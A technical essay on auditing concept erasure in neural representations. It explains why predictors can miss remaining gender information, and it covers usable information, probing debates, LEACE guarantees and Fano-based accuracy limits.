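The results don't support this inference. A network of this kind needs only two hidden units to copy any logistic predictor, because max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a. The best such network is therefore at least as accurate as the best logistic predictor. Where the trained network did worse, the shortfall is due to fitting, apart from sampling noise. It was 6.5 percentage points on the retrained ModelNet classifier, and errors of that size could also cause the network to miss nonlinear information.

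The choice of predictor also affects the paper's main measure, which is how much more accurately a predictor finds the class in an unlearned model than in a retrained one. For Boundary Unlearning on CIFAR-10, the difference is 4.8 points with the logistic predictor but only 0.4 with the network. An auditor who used only the network, the richer predictor, would have seen almost no difference from retraining.

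### Training that fails

A family of predictors can contain an excellent one that the training procedure doesn't find. Suppose a representation consists of 768 independent random signs, and the label is the product of two of them. A decision tree of depth two can express this rule by splitting on one relevant coordinate and then the other. But the usual algorithm builds the tree one split at a time, choosing the split that most improves prediction immediately. No single coordinate improves prediction on its own, so the first choice is effectively random and has a 2/768 (0.3%) chance of being a relevant coordinate. If the first split is on any other coordinate, the finished tree almost always predicts at chance.

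Gradient descent has a similar difficulty. With small initial weights, a network of tanh units responds almost linearly to its input, and the product of two signs has no linear component. The loss can therefore stay near the target's entropy for many epochs, and an auditor who stops training after ten epochs without improvement may stop before it falls.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports a severe case of failed predictor training. Akbari et al. trained an encoder with four hidden layers to remove an attribute. The attribute was apparently gender, in BERT representations of short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, where 53.7% of the texts describe men. Networks with two hidden layers of 128 units did no better than guessing at predicting the attribute from the encoder's output, but a support vector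 machine with a radial basis function kernel reached about 80% accuracy on the same output.

If that accuracy holds for new texts, the leak is substantial. A guess that is right 80% of the time leaves at most 0.72 bits of uncertainty about a two-valued label. The label's entropy is 0.996 bits, so the encoder's output contained at least 0.27 bits about gender. The estimate based on the networks alone would have been roughly zero.

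Akbari and colleagues then replaced the encoder's output with a smaller set of functions computed from it. Networks of the same kind, trained on these functions, came close to the SVM's accuracy. By the data processing inequality, computing the functions cannot have added information about gender, so the earlier networks had missed information that was present. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to "training difficulty". Their procedure selects functions that have no covariance with gender in the data used to compute them, so the improvement probably did not come from making gender linearly readable.

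The SVM may have succeeded because it can follow a very irregular boundary and because its training problem is convex, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum as a network can. It classifies a case by a weighted vote of training cases, with a weight proportional to exp(−γd²) at distance d. With γ = 10, the setting that gave 80%, this factor is 0.90 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.00005 at a distance of 1, so only close neighbors matter. Akbari and colleagues point out that a deterministic encoder may intermix the two groups without making them overlap, and that this mixing can be reversible. A network would then have to fit a highly irregular boundary by gradient descent.

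Failed training is easy to confuse with a narrow family, because in both cases the loss stays near the target's entropy. The difference is that when training has failed, the result changes with the random seed, the learning rate or the length of training, or another method succeeds on the same data. A quick test is to give 200 cases random labels and train the network on them alone. A network with thousands of weights should memorize nearly all of them, and if it doesn't, the settings or the inputs need checking. Passing shows only that the optimizer works at all, so the planted-signal control is still necessary.

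Akbari and colleagues treat a network's failure to memorize its training data as evidence that the attribute has been erased. As their full method proceeds, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers falls almost to chance, which they attribute to overlap between the two groups. Failed training could produce the same fall. Their SVM also ended near chance, which is more persuasive because the SVM had found the attribute where the networks could not.

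### Too few samples

In large samples, overfitting lowers the held-out score of an unpenalized logistic predictor by about d/(2N) nats per case, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of training cases. It raises the training score by about the same amount. The held-out score does not reveal a signal smaller than this loss. For example, if a representation has 768 coordinates and the best logistic predictor would score 0.030 nats, a predictor trained on 12,800 cases would score about zero on average on held-out cases.

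| Training cases | Cost in nats | Expected held-out score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.038 | −0.008 |
| 20,000 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 40,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 80,000 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

With 10,000 training cases, the held-out score is negative even with an unlimited test set, so an auditor who stopped at that training size would report that there is no mutual information.

A wide gap between the training and held-out scores suggests that the sample is too small. In the first row, the training score would be about 0.068 nats. The average of the two scores, 0.030, hints that a signal exists, but it is not a lower bound on the mutual information. A more reliable check is to train on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If the held-out score is still rising at the end, the sample is too small to conclude that the information is absent.

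Flexible predictors usually need more data than this formula suggests. The amount needed also depends on how the representation arranges the information. In Foresti and colleagues' benchmark, critics missed much of the shared class information in raw images of digits but captured nearly all of it in compact embeddings of photographs.

An auditor can reduce overfitting by penalizing large weights or using fewer inputs, but both remedies can also hide a signal.

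### Poor scaling and low-variance directions

Suppose one coordinate of a representation is 0.01 for texts about women and −0.01 for texts about men, in equal numbers, while the other coordinates are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1. The small coordinate contains the full bit of information about the label. An unpenalized logistic predictor could use this coordinate by giving it a very large weight w, but auditors usually add a penalty on squared weights. With a penalty of 0.005w², the best weight is only 0.5, so the predictor gives the right label a probability of 50.1% and scores 0.004 bits. If the auditor first multiplies the coordinate by 100, the best weight under the same penalty is 3.4, the probability rises to 97% and the score is 0.95 bits.

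Gradient descent has the same effect even without a penalty, because the contribution of a coordinate 100 times smaller initially grows 10,000 times more slowly. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the predictor would score about 0.04 bits on the small coordinate after 10,000 steps, compared with above 0.99 bits on the rescaled coordinate.

An auditor can test for this problem by rescaling every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling leaves the mutual information unchanged, so any change in the score must come from the predictor.

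Standardizing each coordinate does not always help. Let A be a standard Gaussian unrelated to gender, let G be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let the representation have the coordinates Z₁ = A + 0.01G and Z₂ = A. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of about 1, so standardizing barely changes them. Their difference, Z₁ − Z₂ = 0.01G, determines gender exactly but has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight separately have the same limitation. The auditor would need to whiten the representation, which means rotating and rescaling it until every direction has the same variance.

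Whitening enlarges directions that contain only noise. It also requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix, so it works poorly when there are few samples per coordinate. An auditor can run the predictor on raw, standardized and whitened versions of the representations and use validation data to choose among them.

Principal component analysis, often used to shorten a representation before prediction, does the opposite of whitening because it keeps only the directions with the most variance. In the example, the difference between the coordinates accounts for 0.0025% of the total variance. An auditor who kept 99.9% of the variance would discard this difference, which carries all the information about gender, and would correctly find none in the shortened representation.

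Distance-based methods are also sensitive to scale. With 767 noise coordinates, the squared distance between two cases is typically around 1,500, and a difference in gender adds only 0.0004 to it. A case's neighbors then share its label no more often than chance.

### An adversary trained together with the encoder

Many erasure methods train two networks together. An adversary learns to predict the attribute S from the representation Z, while the encoder that produces Z learns to increase the adversary's loss. The adversary's loss, like any predictor's, is the true conditional entropy plus the gap, so researchers may be wrong to conclude that the attribute is gone when the adversary ends at chance.

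Training rewards the encoder equally for two ways of raising the adversary's loss. The encoder can remove information about S from Z, which raises the conditional entropy H(S | Z), or it can encode the information in a form the current adversary can't decode, which widens the gap between the loss and H(S | Z).

Suppose the representation has two coordinates, and the encoder places women at 1 and men at −1 along some direction. A linear adversary learns to predict gender from that direction. If the encoder then rotates the direction by 90 degrees, the adversary's accuracy drops to 50%, although the representation still determines gender. If the encoder rotates the direction again each time the adversary adjusts, the adversary's accuracy may stay near 50% throughout training while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

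Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed early on that an adversary's failure can be misleading. They removed emojis and user mentions from tweets, then trained encoders on the remaining text to predict either the sentiment of the removed emojis (positive or negative) or whether the tweet had mentioned another user.

The attributes to hide were the author's race, gender and age group. A model assigned the race labels from the author's location and words, with African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. The race data had 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets. The gender and age data had 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, which annotators labeled using the authors' online profiles. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing gives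 50% accuracy.

The encoder was a recurrent network that turned each tweet into 300 numbers, and the adversary had one hidden layer. For emoji sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy after 50 epochs was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%. The next table gives the new predictor's accuracy for each combination, with and without adversarial training of the encoder. The last column gives the minimum mutual information implied by the accuracy after adversarial training, which is 1 minus the entropy of a coin with that bias.

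| Task and attribute | Without adversary | With adversary | Implied minimum in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.010 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.050 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.021 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.015 |

The adversaries all had accuracies of around 50%. Adversarial training had therefore removed some information, but only a little for gender and age. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain the race results. The gender and age results are less certain because those tweets came from only 436 users, who may have appeared in both the training and development data.

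Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the encoder had removed the information only from its representations of the tweets it was trained on. The information remained even in those representations, since new predictors trained on 90% of the training tweets reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy on the other 10%. On 166,000 further tweets not used in the adversarial training, race could be predicted with 59.7% accuracy in the sentiment setting.

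A stronger adversary did not stop the leak. Elazar and Goldberg widened its hidden layer from 300 to as many as 8,000 units, gave its loss more weight, and trained up to five adversaries at once. With ten, the encoder no longer learned its main task. For sentiment and race, none of the wider adversaries improved on the original, and five adversaries together reduced the new predictor's accuracy only from 56.0% to 54.8%. Rare words may explain part of the leak, since the tweets whose race label new predictors consistently got right contained rarer words. Such words are strongly associated with one group but appear too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

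The pattern appears in biology as well. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained networks to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding other attributes of the samples, a category that includes tissue, sex and laboratory protocol. During training, the adversary's loss rose and then leveled off, as expected if the attributes were disappearing. But a logistic predictor trained on the finished representation still recovered a considerable part of this information. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversary was weighted more heavily in training, though not consistently.

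Paul and colleagues suggest that a weak adversary may be one cause. Another is that some attributes are related to age in the data. A representation that predicts age well must then also contain some information about those attributes, and no adversary could remove all of it without making the age predictions worse.

An adversary can miss information because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. The remedy is to freeze the encoder and train new predictors from scratch until their validation loss stops improving. If they predict better than the adversary, the changing encoder caused its failure. Sanchez and colleagues used a discriminator to separate the shared and exclusive codes of an image. Its failure while the encoder is still changing is likewise not evidence that the codes are independent.

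### A dependence that no method can detect

Some information would remain hidden even if the auditor avoided all these problems. Suppose we divide the space of representations into M equally likely cells and toss a fair coin once for each cell to label every case in it. The representation then determines the label. For large M, almost exactly half of the cells have each label, so the mutual information is practically 1 bit.

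An auditor draws N cases. Compare this with a second situation, in which a new coin toss decides the label of every case and the mutual information is zero. As long as no cell occurs twice in the sample, both situations generate the data in the same way, with one independent fair toss per case. Only a repeated cell can reveal the difference. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of cases, and each pair shares a cell with probability 1/M, so

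P(some cell occurs twice) ≤ N(N − 1) / (2M).

With N = 10,000 and M = 10 billion, this is 0.5%. Averaged over all ways of labeling the cells, the probability of any finding differs by at most 0.5 percentage points between the two situations. A method that wrongly reports a dependence in 5% of datasets where the variables are independent will detect this full bit of mutual information at most 5.5% of the time. The result holds for every network, kernel or estimator, with any amount of computing power. The 10,000 cases include the training, validation and test data.

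Ten billion cells is a realistic number. Cutting each of 34 independent coordinates into a high and a low half gives 17 billion, and BERT's representation has 768 coordinates. Repeats are so rare in this example that the estimate is near zero when the true mutual information is a full bit. The same rarity limits how large a guaranteed lower bound can be in the proof by McAllester and Stratos.

More data would eventually help, but a test of whether cases in the same cell share a label would need far less of it than a predictor would. With about 316,000 cases, roughly five pairs would share a cell, and the labels in every pair would agree. If the labels were independent, the probability of five agreements would be 1/32. A predictor that had memorized all 316,000 cases would have the labels for only 0.003% of the cells, so its expected score would be about 0.00003 bits. An auditor who suspects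 a very irregular arrangement should therefore also check whether the closest pairs of representations share a label more often than chance.

To exclude such cases, the auditor has to assume that similar representations have similar probabilities for the label. One precise version is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the probability can change per unit of distance. Suppose the representation has ten coordinates between 0 and 1, and the probability of a label changes by at most 10 percentage points over a distance of 0.1. Dividing each coordinate into ten intervals again gives 10 billion boxes. If the probability has to return to 50% at the edge of each box, it stays between 45% and 55% inside. This version of the construction can therefore hide less than 0.01 bits of information.

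The condition helps less as the number of coordinates grows, because many more separate regions can fit at the same distance from each other. We then need a second assumption, such as that the label depends on only a few directions or on combinations of only a few coordinates. Abdelaleem and colleagues' good results with 500 dimensions and few samples relied on such a structure.

Kernel methods also rely on a smoothness assumption. Akbari and colleagues explicitly assume that any dependence is smooth, because with a finite sample, a sufficiently complex function will show an apparent dependence even between independent variables. Their method measures dependence using functions whose norm, a measure of complexity set by the kernel, is 1. For a radial basis function kernel k, a function f can change between two points x and x′ by at most its norm times √(2 − 2k(x, x′)). With γ = 10 and points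 0.01 apart, a function with norm 1 can change by at most 0.045. A function that jumps from −1 to 1 over that distance needs a norm of at least about 45.

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for information that a network's later layers use, since those layers also have to learn to extract it from a finite sample. The assumption is less safe for an encoder trained to hide an attribute, because any arrangement, even a very irregular one, lowers the encoder's loss if it defeats the adversary. An auditor who reports that predictors found nothing should therefore state what kind of dependence the predictors could have detected, such as one that varies slowly over the typical distance between neighboring cases and involves only a few directions.

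## Absent, or out of reach of a given predictor

"This representation contains no information about gender" can mean two things. It can mean that the representation and the label are statistically independent, so no method could predict the label better than guessing. It can also mean that no predictor of a stated kind, such as a linear classifier, does better than guessing, which can be true even when the representation and the label are not independent. In the two-sign example, no logistic predictor on the two coordinates does better than guessing, although the coordinates contain 0.320 bits about the label.

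### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure for the weaker claim. It starts from a predictive family V, the set of predictors an observer may use. The observer must be able to ignore X, so if a predictor in V outputs some distribution for one input, V must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution for every input. Linear models and neural networks usually meet this condition, because the observer can set the input weights to zero.

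The V-entropy H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected loss that predictors in V can reach or approach when they receive X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without it. The difference is the usable information, or V-information:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, it contains the true conditional distribution, so the usable information equals the mutual information. With a smaller family, the usable information is less than or equal to the mutual information, provided that Y is a label and V includes every constant guess. Any shortfall is then the part of the gap caused by V being too narrow.

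With numerical targets, usable information can exceed mutual information. Xu and colleagues show that for linear predictors that output a Gaussian with a fixed variance of ½, usable information equals R² times the variance of the target. For the two noisy copies of a coin flip in the section on the lower bound, this gives 0.99 nats, although their mutual information is at most 0.693 nats. The fixed variance fits the target poorly when the predictor is not given X, which makes H_V(Y) too large.

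Computation can also increase usable information. Giving a logistic predictor the product of the two signs raises its usable information from 0 to 0.320 bits, while the mutual information stays the same. The data processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information. If the mutual information at one layer of a deep network were zero, no later layer that used only its output could recover the attribute, but if only the linearly usable information is zero, the next layer may compute a feature that makes the attribute linearly readable.

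Usable information also depends on which family of predictors the encoder was trained against. On three fairness datasets, Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network, then tried to recover the attribute with other types. The type used in training usually recovered the least information about the attribute.

### What the estimation guarantee covers

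Xu and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate usable information if the family is not too complex. Let Î_V be the usable information calculated on the N sampled cases themselves, using the best predictors in V for that sample. If every log probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

| Î_V − I_V | ≤ 4R + 2B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N ).

R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well the family's log probabilities can match random signs on N cases. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

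This guarantee holds however the representation encodes the attribute, but only for predictors in V. It also assumes that training finds the best predictor for the sample. That is realistic for logistic regression, whose loss is convex, but not for a deep network.

The bound is also wide. If an auditor limits all probabilities to between 1% and 99%, so that B is 4.6, and wants 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.25 nats with 10,000 cases. That is more than a third of the entropy of a balanced binary label. Reducing the term to 0.01 nats would take about 6 million cases. The held-out score with its standard error is much more precise, but it describes one trained predictor, not the whole family.

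### Information behind a key

Encryption shows how much mutual information and usable information can differ. Suppose each representation is a 128-bit block made by encrypting a gender label and 127 random bits with a standard cipher, using the same 128-bit key for every text. Encryption with a fixed key is reversible, so the block determines the label and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. Anyone with the key can decrypt a block and read the label.

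An auditor without the key should expect a score near zero even after training a network on millions of labeled encrypted blocks, because cryptographers design ciphers to resist attackers who have such examples. Memorizing blocks does not help, because the random bits make repeats extremely unlikely.

The sample of randomly labeled cells in the previous section was too small to reveal the dependence. Here, each labeled block rules out about half of the wrong keys, so 200 blocks almost certainly identify the right one, but finding it takes too much computation. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and testing a billion billion per second would take about 10 trillion years.

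The example also shows why an auditor should describe the predictive family carefully. Decrypting with one known key takes little computation, so a network of moderate size could do it with the key built into its weights. The usable information for the family of all networks of that size is therefore the full bit, but training has no practical way to find the right network. An auditor whose deep network scores zero can report that this training procedure found nothing, but can't rule out that some network of that size would succeed.

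If the system instead flipped each label according to a fresh coin toss and encoded only the result, the representation would be independent of gender. The mutual information would be zero, so no amount of computation would help a predictor recover gender from the representation.

An ordinary network is unlikely to learn a strong cipher. But when an encoder trains together with the layers that use its output, they resemble two parties with a shared key. The later layers can learn an unusual code as it develops, whereas the auditor's predictor has to learn it afterwards.

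### The dispute over simple predictors

Interpretability researchers have disagreed for years about how powerful a predictor should be. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worry that a powerful predictor may learn a task with little help from the representation. They predicted parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in its context. The table compares percentage accuracy on this task with that on the control task, which assigns a random label to each distinct word.

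| Predictor | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three predictors do equally well on the real task, but the large network is much better at memorizing arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the representation. They favor predictors that are much more accurate on the real task than on the arbitrary labels, and they obtained such predictors by using fewer hidden units, fewer training examples or a penalty on large weights.

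Pimentel and colleagues reject this approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They hold that a predictor's purpose is to estimate mutual information, so the best-performing predictor is always preferable. In their view, a predictor cannot learn the task from a representation that lacks the information, and memorization should not be penalized because it is part of knowing a language.

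They acknowledge an awkward consequence of their position. If BERT gives every sentence a different representation, the sentence can in principle be recovered from it. The representation then contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect predictor would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues also found that even strong predictors can miss some of the information in a representation. They trained 50 networks for each estimate and compared BERT with vectors that depend only on the word, not its context. They argue that BERT cannot contain less information than these vectors, yet the estimate for parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They conclude that researchers need a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, and mention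 usable information as a candidate.

Hewitt and Liang are therefore measuring the information a simple predictor can use, while Pimentel and colleagues are measuring all the information the representation contains.

Zhu and Rudzicz defend the distinction between a rich representation and a predictor that has learned the task. They also argue that the two camps' criteria for selecting predictors are nearly equivalent, but their derivation assumes that the control task's random labels are independent of the representation, which is false if the representation identifies the word. The experimental support is also weak. Across more than 10,000 settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz point out that this is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion.

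### Charging for complexity

A third approach allows complex predictors but penalizes their complexity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including the bits required for the predictor.

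They calculate this code length in two ways. In the variational code, the sender transmits the predictor's weights at limited precision, then the labels. The weights take more bits the further their distribution moves from a prior that the two parties agreed on. In the online code, the sender transmits a first block of labels without a predictor. Both parties then train the same predictor on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block in fewer bits. The parties repeat this, retraining on all the labels sent so far, until every label has been sent. The online code is shorter when the predictor learns from few examples.

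For the first context-dependent layer of ELMo, Voita and Titov report accuracies of 97.5% for parts of speech and 91.9% for random labels. The online code lengths are 96 kilobits for the parts of speech and 515 for the random labels, so the two tasks differ much more clearly in effort than in accuracy.

The online code can also test whether information has been removed from a representation, and *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses it to measure how well demographic attributes can still be predicted. For balanced labels, a code shorter than one bit per label is strong evidence of a leak, because if the labels are independent of the representation, the chance of saving k bits in total is at most 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

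Failure to save any bits is much weaker evidence. The representation from the previous section has 768 coordinates, and the best logistic predictor gains 0.030 nats per case from it. Suppose the sender transmits the first 5,000 labels without a predictor, then doubles the total sent at each step. Overfitting adds roughly 768/2 = 384 nats to the code per doubling. With 20,000 cases, the predictor saves 450 nats but overfitting adds 768, so the code is longer than one that ignores the representation. With 80,000 cases, the predictor saves 2,250 nats and overfitting adds 1,536, so the code is 714 nats shorter and the leak is obvious.

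### Why removal claims reverse the worry

A powerful predictor makes it easier to support the claim that a representation encodes grammar, so a simple one is the cautious choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for AI safety, still warns that high accuracy may reflect the predictor's capacity, and presents control tasks as a way to check for this. For the claim that gender information has been removed, the cautious choice is the strongest predictor available, because a weak one could miss information that remains.

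Small hidden layers, small training sets and heavy penalties on the weights are recommended for making a predictor selective, but they can also make it miss information that is present. An auditor who follows this standard advice for interpretability work may get a near-zero estimate for that reason alone.

Memorization by the predictor also counts differently for an auditor than for an interpretability researcher. Suppose a predictor learns from its training data which first names belong to women, and uses names encoded in the representation to predict gender in new texts. The researcher may object that the predictor has supplied the knowledge about names. The auditor counts this as a leak, because anyone with a list of women's names could make the same predictions.

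### What linear guardedness guarantees

The main advantage of a claim restricted to a given class of predictors is that it can be proved. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as linearly guarded if no linear predictor of an attribute beats the best constant guess under any nonnegative loss that is convex in the predictor's output, such as cross-entropy or squared error. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the representation's average is the same for every value of the attribute, or equivalently, when every coordinate has zero covariance with every attribute indicator.

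The previous section showed that a logistic predictor does no better than a constant when all groups have the same average representation. The same is true of a linear predictor under any convex loss. Replacing each score in a group with the group's average score cannot raise the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, this average is its score at the group's average representation, which is the same for every group. All groups therefore get the same score, so a constant predictor does at least as well.

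LEACE is a formula that equalizes the averages while changing the representation as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change. For a two-valued attribute, let μ be the average representation, Σ its covariance matrix, which we assume to be invertible, and s the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the attribute. The formula then reduces to

r(x) = x − s · [ sᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ] / [ sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s ].

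In the low-variance example from the previous section, Z₁ = A + 0.01G and Z₂ = A, where G is gender and A is unrelated to it. Only Z₁ covaries with gender, so an orthogonal projection would set Z₁ to zero. LEACE instead subtracts Z₁ − Z₂ from Z₁, which leaves A in both coordinates and changes Z₁ by only 0.01.

In this example gender is gone completely, because it affected only the average. The two-sign representation already has equal averages, so LEACE leaves it unchanged and the 0.320 bits remain. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that the proof gives no protection against nonlinear predictors. They conjecture that it is intractable to stop a general nonlinear adversary from recovering the attribute without destroying useful content, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They note that in the worst case the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted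 form.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the accuracy of linear predictors, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose women and men are equally common, and one coordinate is 0 for every text about a man. For texts about women, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. The average is 0 for both groups, so logistic regression learns nothing from it. But a rule that guesses "woman" whenever the coordinate exceeds 0.5 is right 95% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other. In this example the AUROC is 0.90, while an uninformative score would give 0.50.

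Finally, the proof applies to the distribution whose averages and covariances go into the formula. If an auditor estimates them from N texts, small differences between the group averages remain in new texts. In large samples, a linear predictor can gain about as much information from these differences as it lost to overfitting in the previous section, or 0.038 nats for 768 coordinates and 10,000 texts.

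### When another classifier uses the guarded representation

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) call a representation guarded if its usable information about an attribute is below a small threshold ε. They ask whether decisions based on a linearly guarded representation can still reveal the attribute.

For yes-or-no decisions by a linear classifier, they prove that the decisions also contain less than ε of usable information about a two-valued attribute. However, the proof applies to a modified family whose predictors can output only two probabilities, depending on which side of a boundary a case falls. Without this modification, the result can fail. In the example with the values 1 and −9, an ordinary logistic predictor finds no information about gender, but the decision "above 0.5" reveals 0.76 bits, so equal averages alone do not stop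 yes-or-no decisions from revealing the attribute.

A second result uses accuracy and is easier to apply. Suppose women and men are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the attribute more than 1 percentage point better than chance. Then the shares of women and men that any linear classifier labels "yes" can differ by at most 2 percentage points.

With more than two classes, the protection can fail completely. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the class chosen by a linear output layer can reveal linearly erased information even though the layer's raw scores cannot, because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step. Earlier researchers had argued that such a layer could not recover the information. In the two-sign example, a linear classifier with four classes can identify which combination of signs occurred. A logistic predictor that receives only the chosen class then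 scores the full 0.320 bits.

Classifiers with four to eight classes recovered almost all the gender information from BERT representations of biographies after gender had been linearly erased. These classifiers were trained to reveal gender, so the result shows that such recovery is possible, but not that an ordinary profession classifier would do the same. In a separate test with pairs of professions, ordinary classifiers revealed much less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it.

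Belrose and colleagues report a related result for a classifier trained to predict professions. They measured how much the classifier's success at recognizing each profession differed between women and men. Linear erasure reduced the typical difference from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158. One cause may be that the classifier chooses among many professions. The erased representations may also have equal averages for women and men overall but different averages within a profession, a distinction that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats explicitly.

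### Information beyond a baseline

An auditor may therefore want to know what a representation reveals about gender beyond what profession reveals. Subtracting the score for profession alone from the score for the representation alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose profession determines gender in half of the biographies, and the representation determines it only in the other half. Each source alone provides 0.5 bits, so the difference is zero. Together they provide the full bit, so the representation adds 0.5 bits to what profession reveals.

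Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by training one predictor on the baseline B alone and another on the baseline and the representation together. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X).

They used conditional probing to compare the two context-dependent layers of ELMo, with the word's own vector as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The smaller gap shows that much of the second layer's apparent deficit was in information that the word's own vector already provided.

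A poorly trained baseline predictor makes the estimate too high, so it is not a lower bound on the conditional mutual information. An estimate near zero also supports only a narrow claim, because a representation could reveal a person's profession, and through it their gender, and still add nothing beyond the baseline.

### When the restricted claim is enough

Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the predictive family for reasons outside the theory. For a removal claim, the choice should depend on who or what will read the representation.

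| Reader | What the auditor needs to show |
|---|---|
| A fixed linear layer with known weights | The layer's outputs are independent of the attribute |
| A linear predictor of the attribute, trained later with a convex loss | Group averages are equal on new data |
| A yes-or-no linear classifier, trained later | No linear boundary predicts the attribute better than guessing |
| A classifier with several classes, or further network layers | Predictors at least as flexible as the whole remaining computation fail |
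| Anyone, using any method | The representation and the attribute are independent |

The restricted claim is most useful when only a known linear layer uses the representation. If the layer's weights are fixed, the auditor can estimate the mutual information between the attribute and the layer's outputs instead of the full representation. For a layer with a single output, this is a one-dimensional problem, and a histogram of the outputs for each group will often reveal any dependence. The result stops applying if someone retrains the layer, adds another one after it or publishes the representations.

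## What a small true value still permits

Suppose the true mutual information between a representation and a balanced gender label is 0.01 bits. This value limits how well anyone can predict gender from the representation on average. Individual texts can still reveal far more than the average, and the limit applies only to the activations and population the auditor measured.

### From bits to accuracy

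Fano's inequality converts the true mutual information, I, into a maximum accuracy. A guess that is right with probability a leaves at most h(a) bits of uncertainty about the label, where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. The uncertainty left after seeing the representation is 1 − I, so any guess based on it must satisfy 1 − I ≤ h(a). For small I, the maximum accuracy is about 0.5 + 0.59√I. Because of the square root, removing 99% of the information reduces the maximum advantage over chance by only 90%.

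The best accuracy is also at least (1 + I)/2. A coin's entropy is at least twice the probability of its less likely side, so the best guesser's error rate is at most half the remaining uncertainty.

| Mutual information in bits | Best accuracy is at least | Best accuracy is at most | Largest difference in "yes" rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 68.4% | 36.8 points |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 55.9% | 11.8 points |
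| 0.001 | 50.05% | 51.9% | 3.7 points |

The last column gives the largest possible difference between the shares of women and men who receive a "yes" when a yes-or-no decision uses only the representation. At 0.01 bits, a system could accept 55.9% of men and 44.1% of women, a difference most employers would not consider negligible.

These limits apply to one text at a time. If someone has 101 texts by the same author and guesses the author's gender from each with 55.9% accuracy and independent errors, the majority of those guesses is correct about 88% of the time.

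The limits also assume a balanced label. A medical condition that affects 1% of people has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, so a representation with 0.08 bits of information about it would identify nearly everyone affected. Even 0.01 bits could identify about 15% of them with certainty. For a rare attribute, the auditor should therefore report the value both in bits and as a share of the label's entropy.

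### Concentrated leakage

The accuracy in the table is highest when every text shifts the odds slightly, and lowest when a few texts reveal gender completely and the rest reveal nothing. If 1% of texts determine gender completely, the average is 0.01 × 1 bit = 0.01 bits, and the best accuracy is 50.5%. In a collection of 100,000 biographies, that would reveal the gender of 1,000 people with certainty. Rare words, which may explain part of the leak in Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, could produce this kind of concentrated leak.

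Accuracy is a poor way to detect a concentrated leak. With 10,000 test texts, an accuracy of 50.5% is only one standard error above guessing. The held-out score in bits is much more sensitive if the predictor has learned to recognize the revealing texts. Such a predictor gains 1 bit on each of them and nothing on the rest, so its average gain of 0.01 bits is about ten standard errors above zero.

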